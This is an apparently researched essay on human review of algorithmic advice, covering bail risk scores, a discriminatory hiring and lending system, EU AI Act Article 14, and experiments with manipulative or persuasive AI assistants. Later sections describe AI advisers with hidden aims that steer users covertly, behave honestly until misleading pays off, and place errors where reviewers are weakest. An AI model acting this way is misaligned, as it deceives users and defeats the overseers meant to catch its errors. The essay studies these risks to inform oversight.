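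The skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference in skill seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

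These results look much worse for human judgement than those from Dane County, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed. In the Dane County hearings where the judge did not see the algorithm's recommendation, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in only 25%. A harsher rule will usually lead to more unnecessary bail even if it predicts behaviour as well as a more lenient one, so the Dane County results don't show that the judge was better than the algorithm at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

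The mid-Atlantic judges' overrides are also harder to justify than those of the Virginia judges. The law required the mid-Atlantic judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a crime, so they could not legitimately override a score for other reasons, such as a difference in values.

### Who takes the blame

Officials may follow or reject a recommendation because of how the decision will look later. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges in Kentucky who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. In *Who decides?*, an account of this research, McKay (2025) explains that a recommendation changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. The judges therefore weren't responding only to new information about the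 defendant. Albright argues that if a released defendant commits a crime, the mistake does less harm to a judge who can point to a recommendation.

In Virginia, risk scores for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average after the state introduced the scores. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Judges told the researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

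Public scrutiny can also push judges to follow harsh recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Although judges overrode the algorithm less often before elections, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed.

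## Recruiters and loan officers supervising a discriminatory system

Some automated advisers are biased in the same direction in every case. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested how recruiters and loan officers supervise such an adviser. They found that these professionals were as likely to follow a system they had been told was discriminatory as one designed to be fair. The professionals seldom followed either system, which makes the finding harder to interpret.

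### Hiring for sums and lending on trust

The applicants were 528 real adults in Italy and Germany. In February 2023, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also decided how much they would repay if they borrowed 100 points, the loan grew to 300, and they could return any amount, including nothing. On average, they solved 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

Gaudeul and colleagues trained models on these results to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and a score from a motivation questionnaire, which the experiment called an interview. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers did not choose the direction of this bias, which came from patterns in the data. (Leaving out gender does not guarantee fairness, since income can still carry information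 about it.)

That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave 474 of them recommendations from a fair system, 477 recommendations from a discriminatory one and 460 no advice. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and loan officers earned whatever their borrower repaid.

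The system graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, so the screen could show a plus beside "Male" and a minus beside "Female". The researchers had also warned the professionals using the discriminatory system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The bias was therefore consistent and disclosed, and nobody had designed the advice to deceive.

### How much of the bias got through

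Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for someone picking at random. In an early summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit behind the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

The researchers predicted that people would follow the fair system more often than the discriminatory one, but people did not. A difference is hard to detect when people barely use any advice, so the result doesn't show that recruiters who relied heavily on a system would treat a fair one and a discriminatory one alike.

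Ignoring the advice also cost the professionals money. Recruiters who always followed the discriminatory system would have earned about €0.84 more on average, and loan officers about €0.43 more. Following the fair system would have brought smaller gains. These figures probably overstate the gains from both systems, because the models were trained on the same applicants they evaluated. Still, professionals who wanted to avoid discriminating had a small financial incentive to follow the discriminatory system.

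Without advice, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when she and a man were otherwise alike. This preference disappeared with the fair system. With the discriminatory system, the professionals became less likely to choose Italians.

The effect on women is less clear. One passage of the report says that the discriminatory system only reduced the existing preference for women, but the report's summary and an earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, say that it produced a bias against them. The system did turn male professionals' choices against women. The effect on nationality was clearer overall, which is odd because the system gave gender much more weight. Professionals may have been more alert to sexism, or their initial preference for women may have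 offset some of the system's bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues are right to conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination, but the system would almost certainly have discriminated much more on its own. Suppose a man and a woman compete for each of 100 jobs, and the system always recommends the man. Without reviewers, men would get all 100 jobs. Reviewers who accept 55% of the recommendations would hire 55 men and 45 women, which still disadvantages women but removes most of the bias.

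The reviewers would have reduced the discriminatory system's bias by disregarding good and bad recommendations alike. They would reduce a fair system's influence just as much, and a reviewer who relied more on the discriminatory system would let more of its bias through.

The experiment also tested whether accurate and fair advice could help a prejudiced recruiter discriminate more effectively. Suppose a recruiter will hire a woman only if she is at least two points better than the man. If her true quality is 7 and his is 6, a recruiter who follows accurate advice will reject her. Without advice, the recruiter might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire her. In the experiment, the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with advice as without it. This is mildly reassuring, but they mostly ignored the advice, so it had little chance to make their discrimination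 more effective.

### What the professionals said about it

Professionals who used the discriminatory system rated it as no less fair than others rated the fair one. Many of them may not have objected to its criteria. Before choosing, only 17% of all participants called an applicant's gender irrelevant, and only 10% called nationality irrelevant. (The task may have encouraged this, because it described each applicant by just six characteristics and asked how much each one mattered.)

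The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. Several said they would follow their employer's policy rather than their own view of what was fair. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

Many of the professionals thought they were better than a machine at judging how an applicant's characteristics fitted together. The models did combine characteristics, but the simple list of pluses and minuses did not show this. Professionals who received no advice did no better in this task than if they had picked applicants at random.

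Interviews with 13 volunteers can't explain the choices of 1,411 people, but they suggest that greater vigilance would not help when recruiters think the bias serves the employer, because those recruiters have no disagreement with the system to resolve. The applicants, whose interests the system works against, have no part in the review.

### Six recommendations that each look reasonable

Random errors, like those of the robot in the drone study, harm individuals, but over many decisions they don't favour one group. With a consistent bias, the harm accumulates for the same group, and this can happen without any single recommendation looking wrong.

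A hiring system might score applicants out of 100 and add three points for being a man. A woman who is ten points better than a man would still get the recommendation. The extra points would change the result only when she leads by less than three points, and then a reviewer has no strong reason to object to either choice. Random errors of ten or twenty points would sometimes put a plainly weak applicant first, which a reviewer could notice.

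The table shows six closely matched pairs in which this system recommended the man.

| Job | The woman | The man | Reason given for choosing the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine years' experience, bachelor's degree | Five years' experience, master's degree | Better qualified |
| 2 | Five years' experience, master's degree | Nine years' experience, bachelor's degree | More experienced |
| 3 | Test score of 84, good interview | Test score of 76, very good interview | Stronger interview |
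| 4 | Test score of 76, very good interview | Test score of 84, good interview | Higher test score |
| 5 | Ten years at one firm | Ten years at four firms | Broader background |
| 6 | Ten years at four firms | Ten years at one firm | Steadier record |

Any of these recommendations would pass a review, and the stated reason is true each time. The problem shows only when someone compares the rows. A master's degree outweighs four more years of experience in the first job but not in the second, and the difference is which applicant was the man. If six recruiters each handle one job, none of them can see this pattern.

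Even all six together only suggest bias, because a system that tossed a coin between evenly matched applicants would choose six men in a row one time in 64. A weaker bias takes far longer to detect. If a system recommended the man in 55% of such pairs, a statistician would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss at the usual significance threshold. A recruiter who decided and recorded 100 close cases a year would need almost eight years to collect that many.

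The researchers told the professionals in the experiment about the bias, and the screen displayed it. Employers often don't know that their system is biased, so the experiment probably understates how hard such a bias is to catch at work. But employers can examine thousands of past recommendations together, which none of the professionals could do.

### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

The EU's AI Act relies partly on human overseers to protect people from harms like these. Article 14, which covers human oversight, applies to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and software that sorts CVs for recruitment.

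Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
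- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output, in any particular case
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

These duties mostly enable overseers to act, but don't guarantee that they will act well. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study knew about the bias, could see it in the grades and were free to reject every recommendation, yet some of the bias still affected their choices. Awareness of automation bias also addresses only part of the problem, because most of them hardly relied on the system, and reviewers who distrust a machine can still discriminate.

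The law also leaves unclear what the overseer should look for. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and asks whether an employer's overseer must accept the developer's interpretation of fairness. For example, the developer might aim to recommend men and women at equal rates, while the employer wants the highest-scoring applicant whatever the overall result. An overseer could then reject a recommendation that the developer considers fair. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to show that automation bias distorted a decision, and the analysis suggests that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

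Recruiters and loan officers do not have these protections yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as theirs were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready.

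### Can a human overseer make a faulty system more acceptable?

Requiring human oversight could do harm if it reassures people about a system that nobody should be using. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that they wrongly assume people can reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases. Most research shows that they can't, according to Green, so these policies create a false sense of security and lead agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that they might otherwise have rejected.

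The policy also shifts blame to the recruiter. If a hiring system discriminates, its developer can say that the system only made recommendations, and the company that bought it can say that a trained employee approved each one. The recruiter is then held responsible for a pattern that no one could have seen in a single file. Green wrote about governments, but the argument applies at least as well to private employers, because they face less public scrutiny.

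Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency adopted the system. Under this rule, an employer could not answer a finding of bias by pointing to the recruiter who signs off on the decisions.

The best reply to Green is that overseers do more than correct individual recommendations. A rejected borrower can ask a loan officer to reconsider and can supply information the system never had, such as the reason for a missed payment. HIIG, a German research institute that studied credit lending, calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. A court or regulator can also make a named person explain a decision. Someone with the authority to stop the system can do so once evidence of bias emerges, even if they could never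 have found the bias by reviewing cases one at a time.

Each of these benefits depends on something that an overseer alone can't provide. An appeal helps only people who suspect that something went wrong, and rejected job applicants rarely see the other candidates' files. Holding someone to account is fair only if that person had the time, information and authority to decide differently. In its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warns organisations against using human oversight as a fallback for responsibility when a system fails. The power to halt a discriminatory system is of little use unless someone tracks how many people from each group it recommends.

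The reply therefore gives good reasons to keep a person in charge of a system, even one who reviews individual decisions badly. It does not rebut Green's objection to treating human review as a reason to approve a system. An employer that knows its software favours men should fix it or stop using it. The experiment gives no reason to expect a recruiter to correct the bias when reviewing individual applicants.

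## Advisers built to mislead

The discriminatory hiring and lending system had a constant bias, but an adviser that gives bad advice selectively is a harder problem. Bad advice falls into four kinds, based on what determines where the errors occur.

| Kind of bad advice | What determines where the errors occur | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | The robot in the drone study |
| Honestly mistaken | Gaps in the adviser's data or ability | Faulty child-welfare scores in Allegheny County |
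| Consistently biased | A fixed slant | The hiring system that favoured men |
| Chosen for a hidden aim | What serves the aim and what the person will accept | A shopping assistant that secretly promotes one product |

A misaligned AI system could give any kind of bad advice. For example, a system that had learned to please its users might flatter all of them, which is a fixed slant. In the worst case, the system pursues its own aim and chooses its advice to achieve it. Only advice chosen for a hidden aim resembles this worst case, because only its errors depend on what the reviewer is likely to miss.

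Suppose half of all possible errors are conspicuous and half are subtle, and a reviewer catches 90% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The reviewer will catch 50% of errors that occur at random, but only 10% if the adviser makes only subtle errors. Experiments with random errors therefore probably overstate how well people would do against an adviser built to mislead. Audits would also work less well, because a few deliberately chosen errors may leave no visible pattern.

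In the experiments below that tested a hidden aim, the researchers gave the aim to a chatbot and did not tell participants. None of the experiments involved an AI that had developed a hidden aim by itself.

### An assistant with a hidden incentive

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants built on GPT-4o. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden incentive to steer people toward a particular harmful option. The third had the same incentive and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

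Each participant worked through three invented situations, either financial or emotional. The financial ones were about buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or clothes online. One option met the user's needs and budget, and the other three were bad in different ways, for example a cheap product with a costly subscription. The emotional ones were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the others were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

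Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, then rated the options again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as each participant's choice.

| Assistant | Financial: shifted to a harmful option | Financial: shifted to the best option | Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | Emotional: shifted to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
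| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden incentive | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden incentive and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 62.3% instead of 61.4% and 35.8% instead of 28.3%. The published effect sizes match the figures in the table.)

The hidden incentive raised harmful shifts by about 33 percentage points in financial decisions and 30 in emotional ones. The statistical tests treated each person's three decisions as independent, which exaggerates the precision of the results. But differences this large would remain significant even if each person's three decisions had always had the same outcome.

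A "harmful shift" includes moving from one harmful option to another, so 61% is not the share of people the assistant talked out of a good choice. The experiment also had no group without an assistant. Because the neutral assistant led many people to the best option, the gap reflects both the harm done by the misleading assistant and the lack of a helpful one.

Giving the assistant a list of tactics made no visible difference to the share of harmful shifts. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough by itself to cause them, but with roughly 40 people in each group, the financial results are compatible with the tactics causing anything from about 15 percentage points fewer harmful shifts to 11 more. The assistant without the list was also told to influence the user covertly, and it had the results of each participant's personality questionnaire.

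Most participants found the assistants with hidden incentives helpful. In the financial situations, 87% said so of the assistant without tactics and 79% of the one with them, compared with 97.5% for the neutral assistant. Without being asked, about five people (13%) mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the assistant without tactics, and about eleven (29%) did so for the one with tactics. Because these numbers are small, they are only weak evidence that the tactics made the motive easier to detect. In the emotional situations, fewer than 10% of participants mentioned such signs with any assistant.

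A much larger study also found that manipulative tactics often added little. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They distinguish manipulation, which bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, from rational persuasion, which offers evidence the person can weigh. In two groups, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told it to use manipulative cues in one group and not to deceive people or invent information in the other. The remaining participants read one-sided information cards.

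In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did otherwise. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on most measures of belief and behaviour. Both versions clearly outperformed the cards on investment decisions, but results were more mixed on policy and weakest on health supplements. A reviewer who watches for emotional pressure could therefore miss much of an adviser's influence, because ordinary-looking arguments can serve a hidden aim just as well.

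### Explanations for false verdicts

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested single explanations instead of whole conversations. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had written two explanations for each headline, an honest one and a deceptive one that defended the wrong verdict.

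Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison was not preregistered, and part of the difference may come from how far ratings could move. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. If most participants' initial ratings leaned the right way, deceptive explanations could change them more than honest ones could.

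A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Reasons added much less in the trolley and laptop studies, perhaps because those participants already had the relevant facts. An explanation of why a headline is true seems to offer new evidence, so false reasons may mislead people more when they disagree about facts than when they disagree about values.

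Participants did notice some bad reasoning. They believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the explanation did not logically support the verdict than when it did. Similarly, absurd reasons backfired in the laptop study. For true headlines, however, Danry and colleagues found no significant difference between valid and invalid explanations.

People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they were overconfident.

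The AI in this experiment had no aim of its own, and the researchers chose which headlines came with false explanations. Its errors were like the drone robot's in that respect, but the AI also gave arguments for them.

### How persuasive a conversation can be

GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer models persuade people in writing better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

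The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. These percentages approximate how often persuasion reversed people's positions, but they include anyone who would have changed sides without hearing an argument.

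The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters coached on the AI that had beaten them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion whether or not the claims were true. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to participants' sense that the other party had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it, but their experiments did not test this.

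In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with a neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 7p. Donating is real behaviour with a moral side, but most people already think giving to children's charities is good, so the result doesn't show that an AI could talk people into harming someone.

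Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Researchers arranged the persuasive conversations that all these participants had. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that tried to persuade people only when an opportunity arose during ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks without any attempt at persuasion and then for another eight. During those eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued against some participants' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an unmodified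 assistant, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The covert estimate is not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, at the edge of statistical significance, and the open effect was 0.36.

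The covert effect was small partly because the assistant had few chances to raise basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered it. But even for those who heard the argument because of the covert instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A brief aside in a conversation about something else seems to be much weaker than a sustained argument. People who used this assistant were also slightly more likely to find it biased, and less willing to keep using it.

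This is reassuring about chatbots that people use for everyday tasks, but less so about systems that review cases, because a bail recommendation addresses bail without the subject having to come up in conversation. A smaller test in the same project is closer to that situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which described it favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert argument on basic income and half that of the open conversation. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101 standard deviations.

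### From political opinions to moral decisions

The fading of persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues found would protect voters better than it would protect people affected by a reviewer's decision. A political opinion can revert over the following months without having harmed anyone, but a decision to fire a missile or remove a child from home takes effect at once, so an adviser only needs to be persuasive until the person decides.

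The strength of people's views also matters. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled opinions about it. Moral convictions can be much firmer, like those of Wolff's participants who refused to push the stranger off the bridge. But a reviewer opening a new file often has no view of that case, and may accept every moral principle involved while being wrong about what happened.

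Voters can also hear the other side from opponents, journalists and friends, while a reviewer may depend on the adviser to summarise the case. Political experiments could therefore overstate how easily an AI changes people's moral principles and understate how easily it changes their decisions about unfamiliar cases. In the small study where a chatbot covertly shifted moral judgements, the effect grew over two weeks, but participants were only rating scenarios, not making decisions.

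### Professionals, grave stakes and a good record

Unlike the drone study, these experiments used advisers that pushed for a particular outcome and adapted their arguments to the person. The experiments did not test professionals making decisions in their own field. The debaters and canvassers did the persuading, and nearly everyone they and the AI tried to persuade was a member of the public. Professionals might be harder to mislead if they can check the adviser's claims, as the Allegheny screeners could by looking up a family's records. But they might also be overconfident, like the people in the headline experiment who considered themselves well informed.

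The stakes were also low, for good reason. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical choices, excluded people with physical or mental health conditions and told everyone the truth afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. Any harm in the shopping and health tasks would also have fallen on the person deciding, who had a selfish reason to be careful, whereas a reviewer's mistake usually harms someone else.

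None of these experiments let people learn that an adviser was usually right about a certain kind of decision before it misled them, which is perhaps their most important gap. The assistants with hidden incentives promoted a harmful option in every situation. The chatbot that argued about basic income acted as an ordinary assistant in most of its conversations, but nobody could check whether its view of the policy was right. Its covert effect was larger among people who had trusted it beforehand (0.060 standard deviations versus 0.021), though the difference was not statistically significant.

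*Learning to Lie* (2025) found that a secretly adversarial AI assistant could harm a human team's decisions by tracking how much its teammates trusted it.

A good record normally gives people a sound reason to defer to an adviser. Suppose a reviewer and an adviser have disagreed 100 times, and the adviser turned out to be right 90 times. If the adviser's errors occur by chance, the reviewer should usually defer the next time they disagree. But if the adviser gives honest advice until misleading the reviewer would serve its hidden aim, the 90 correct answers are almost no evidence that it is right in that case, and the reviewer could not tell from the record when to stop deferring.

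## How much bad advice a human reviewer stops

In the drone study, participants stopped between a fifth and a third of the robot's wrong identifications. How much bad advice other reviewers stop depends on what they know, when they see the advice and which cases the adviser gets wrong. The table compares the main cases so far.

| Case | Kind of disagreement | Kind of bad advice | Participants | Judged first? | Main result |
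|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone strike | Factual | Random | 135 students, 423 online adults | Yes | Reversed 58% and 67% of identifications when the robot disagreed |
| Aircraft identification | Factual | Random | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Yes | Reversed at most about 46% of choices when the adviser disagreed |
| Simulated flight task | Factual | Errors planted in a mostly reliable aid | 40 students | No | Followed 65% of wrong directives |
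| Soldiers or civilians | Value | Opposite recommendations, no agreed answer | 62 cadets | Yes | 48% changed their answer after the first advice |
| Pushing the stranger (Krügel) | Value | Inconsistent | 767 US residents across two dilemmas | No | Approval 38 points higher after ChatGPT advice to push |
| Pushing the stranger (Wolff) | Value | Scripted, no agreed answer | 134 people whom the advice contradicted | Yes | 11% reversed |
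| Reporting a die roll | Value, with money at stake | Advice to lie | 1,817 online participants | No | Average report rose from 3.99 to 4.60 |
| Child-welfare calls | Mostly factual | Honestly mistaken scores | Call screeners | No | Overrode 43% of wrong "mandatory" labels and under 34% of correct ones |
| Hiring and lending | Both | Consistently biased | 1,411 professionals | No | Followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one |
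| Shopping assistant | Mostly factual | Chosen for a hidden aim | 233 adults | Yes | 61% of financial choices shifted to a harmful option, against 28% with a neutral assistant |

These results aren't directly comparable. A reversal rate, for example, counts only disagreements, while an override rate can include people who never considered the advice. To work out how much bad advice someone stops, a researcher has to know which advice was bad and what the person would have decided alone. The drone study recorded both, but in the dilemmas no one can establish which advice was bad.

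### From reversals to bad advice stopped

Suppose the robot wrongly says that a site holds enemies. If the operator already thought so, the mistake goes through, because participants almost never changed an answer that the robot agreed with. If the operator correctly thought that the site held civilians, they can stop the mistake by keeping their answer. For a choice between two options, therefore:

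share of bad advice stopped = chance of judging rightly alone × (1 − reversal rate)

For the students in the laboratory, this gives

0.721 × (1 − 0.583) = 0.30

and for the online participants

0.650 × (1 − 0.673) = 0.21

Without the robot, they would have got about 72% and 65% of the same cases right.

These figures are rough because people reversed right and wrong answers at different rates. Holbrook and colleagues report that the students were right 53.8% of the time after a disagreement. If first answers were as accurate on those trials as on the others, this figure and the reversal rate together imply that the students gave up about 53% of their correct first answers and 72% of their incorrect ones. They would then have stopped 34% of the bad advice rather than 30%. The published online figures are too inconsistent with each other to allow the same correction.

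The students in the flight task did about as well, stopping 35% of the wrong directives, although they had accurate gauges to check. The formula does not cover problems that an adviser fails to mention.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

A reviewer could stop all bad advice by rejecting every recommendation, so the share of bad advice stopped means little unless we also know how much good advice the reviewer rejects. Based on the same figures, students in the drone study ended up with the wrong answer in about 9% of the cases where the robot was right.

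Suppose these students reviewed 100 recommendations from an adviser that was right 95% of the time, and responded as they did to the robot. They would stop about two of the five bad recommendations but reject about eight of the 95 good ones, so accuracy would fall from 95% to 88%. Their review would improve accuracy only if the adviser was right less than about 80% of the time.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though, and some are much worse than others. In this example, review would still be worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation was at least five times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That could easily be true if accepting it kills someone and rejecting it only causes a delay. (People would probably defer more to an adviser that agreed with them more often, so they would reject less advice of both kinds.)

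Doctors also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave a random subset of 50 physicians access to a chatbot while they worked through written case descriptions. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review that describes the trial, physicians with the chatbot had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

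Some of that loss may have come from the questions the physicians asked, rather than from good answers they rejected. Distrust could also have contributed. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that highly trained experts are the most likely to override algorithmic advice.

### When the adviser is rarely wrong

A very reliable adviser makes fewer mistakes, but each one is harder to catch. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time, the adviser is right 99% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the adviser makes ten mistakes, and the reviewer, judging alone, would disagree with nine of them. But the reviewer would wrongly disagree in 99 other cases.

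The adviser is therefore right in 99 of the 108 disagreements, or 92%. A reviewer who cannot tell when the adviser is wrong should defer to it every time, and would then stop no bad advice. To catch the nine mistakes, the reviewer would have to look for more evidence in all 108 cases.

That calculation assumes that the reviewer examines every case, but people may stop doing so when a machine is usually right. In the flight task, students with the aid missed many of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed almost none.

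Skitka also found that students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). The more often students thought the aid gave wrong directives, the fewer of them they followed (−0.44). The students reported these views after the task, so their answers may partly reflect how they had behaved.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* varied how often the aid failed, which the flight experiment did not. It had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat. They made more identification errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80%. More frequent failures evidently didn't make them careful enough to compensate for the extra bad advice. But both aids failed far more often than most employers would accept, so the experiment can't show how well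 people catch a failure that happens once in a thousand cases.

### When the adviser errs where the reviewer is weakest

The first number in the formula should be the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the adviser gets wrong, which may be much lower than their overall accuracy. Suppose a reviewer, working alone, and an adviser each get ten cases in 100 wrong. If they both get only one of the same cases wrong, the reviewer would be right on nine of the adviser's ten bad cases. With a reversal rate of 50%, the reviewer would stop 45% of the bad advice. If they both get six of the same cases wrong, the reviewer would be right on four and would stop only 20%.

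People and machines are likely to make the same mistakes when they rely on the same information. A reviewer who reads only the system's summary of a case can't notice what it left out. The Allegheny screeners had an advantage because they could consult the family's records.

An adviser can do even more damage if its errors fall on cases where the reviewer is unsure. The students in the drone study were much less confident in the answers they gave up than in those they kept. Suppose half the cases are clear, and a reviewer judges 90% of these correctly and gives way in 30% of disagreements. The other half are unclear, and the reviewer judges 55% of these correctly and gives way in 85% of disagreements. Overall, this reviewer's accuracy and reversal rate are close to those of the students.

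If the adviser's errors fall at random, this reviewer stops about 36% of them. If they all fall on murky cases, the reviewer stops about 8% (0.55 × 0.15). An adviser with a hidden aim would have a reason to choose those cases, though an honest one might also err there if the same cases are hard for everyone.

### Doctors with wrong suggestions

Trained staff can reasonably be expected to do better than the drone participants. They know the work, so they should be right more often, and more confident when they are right. They may also find out which of the machine's recommendations were wrong, whereas the drone participants got no feedback. But this feedback can be one-sided. A bail judge, for example, never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

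The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
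|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Unlike the experiments on hidden aims, this one gave people reason to trust the system by starting with ten correct suggestions. It had no comparison group without them, so it can't show how much they contributed to the later mistakes. A system that was wrong on 30% of the later cases would probably not stay in use for long, and radiologists might catch a smaller share of its errors if those errors were rarer.

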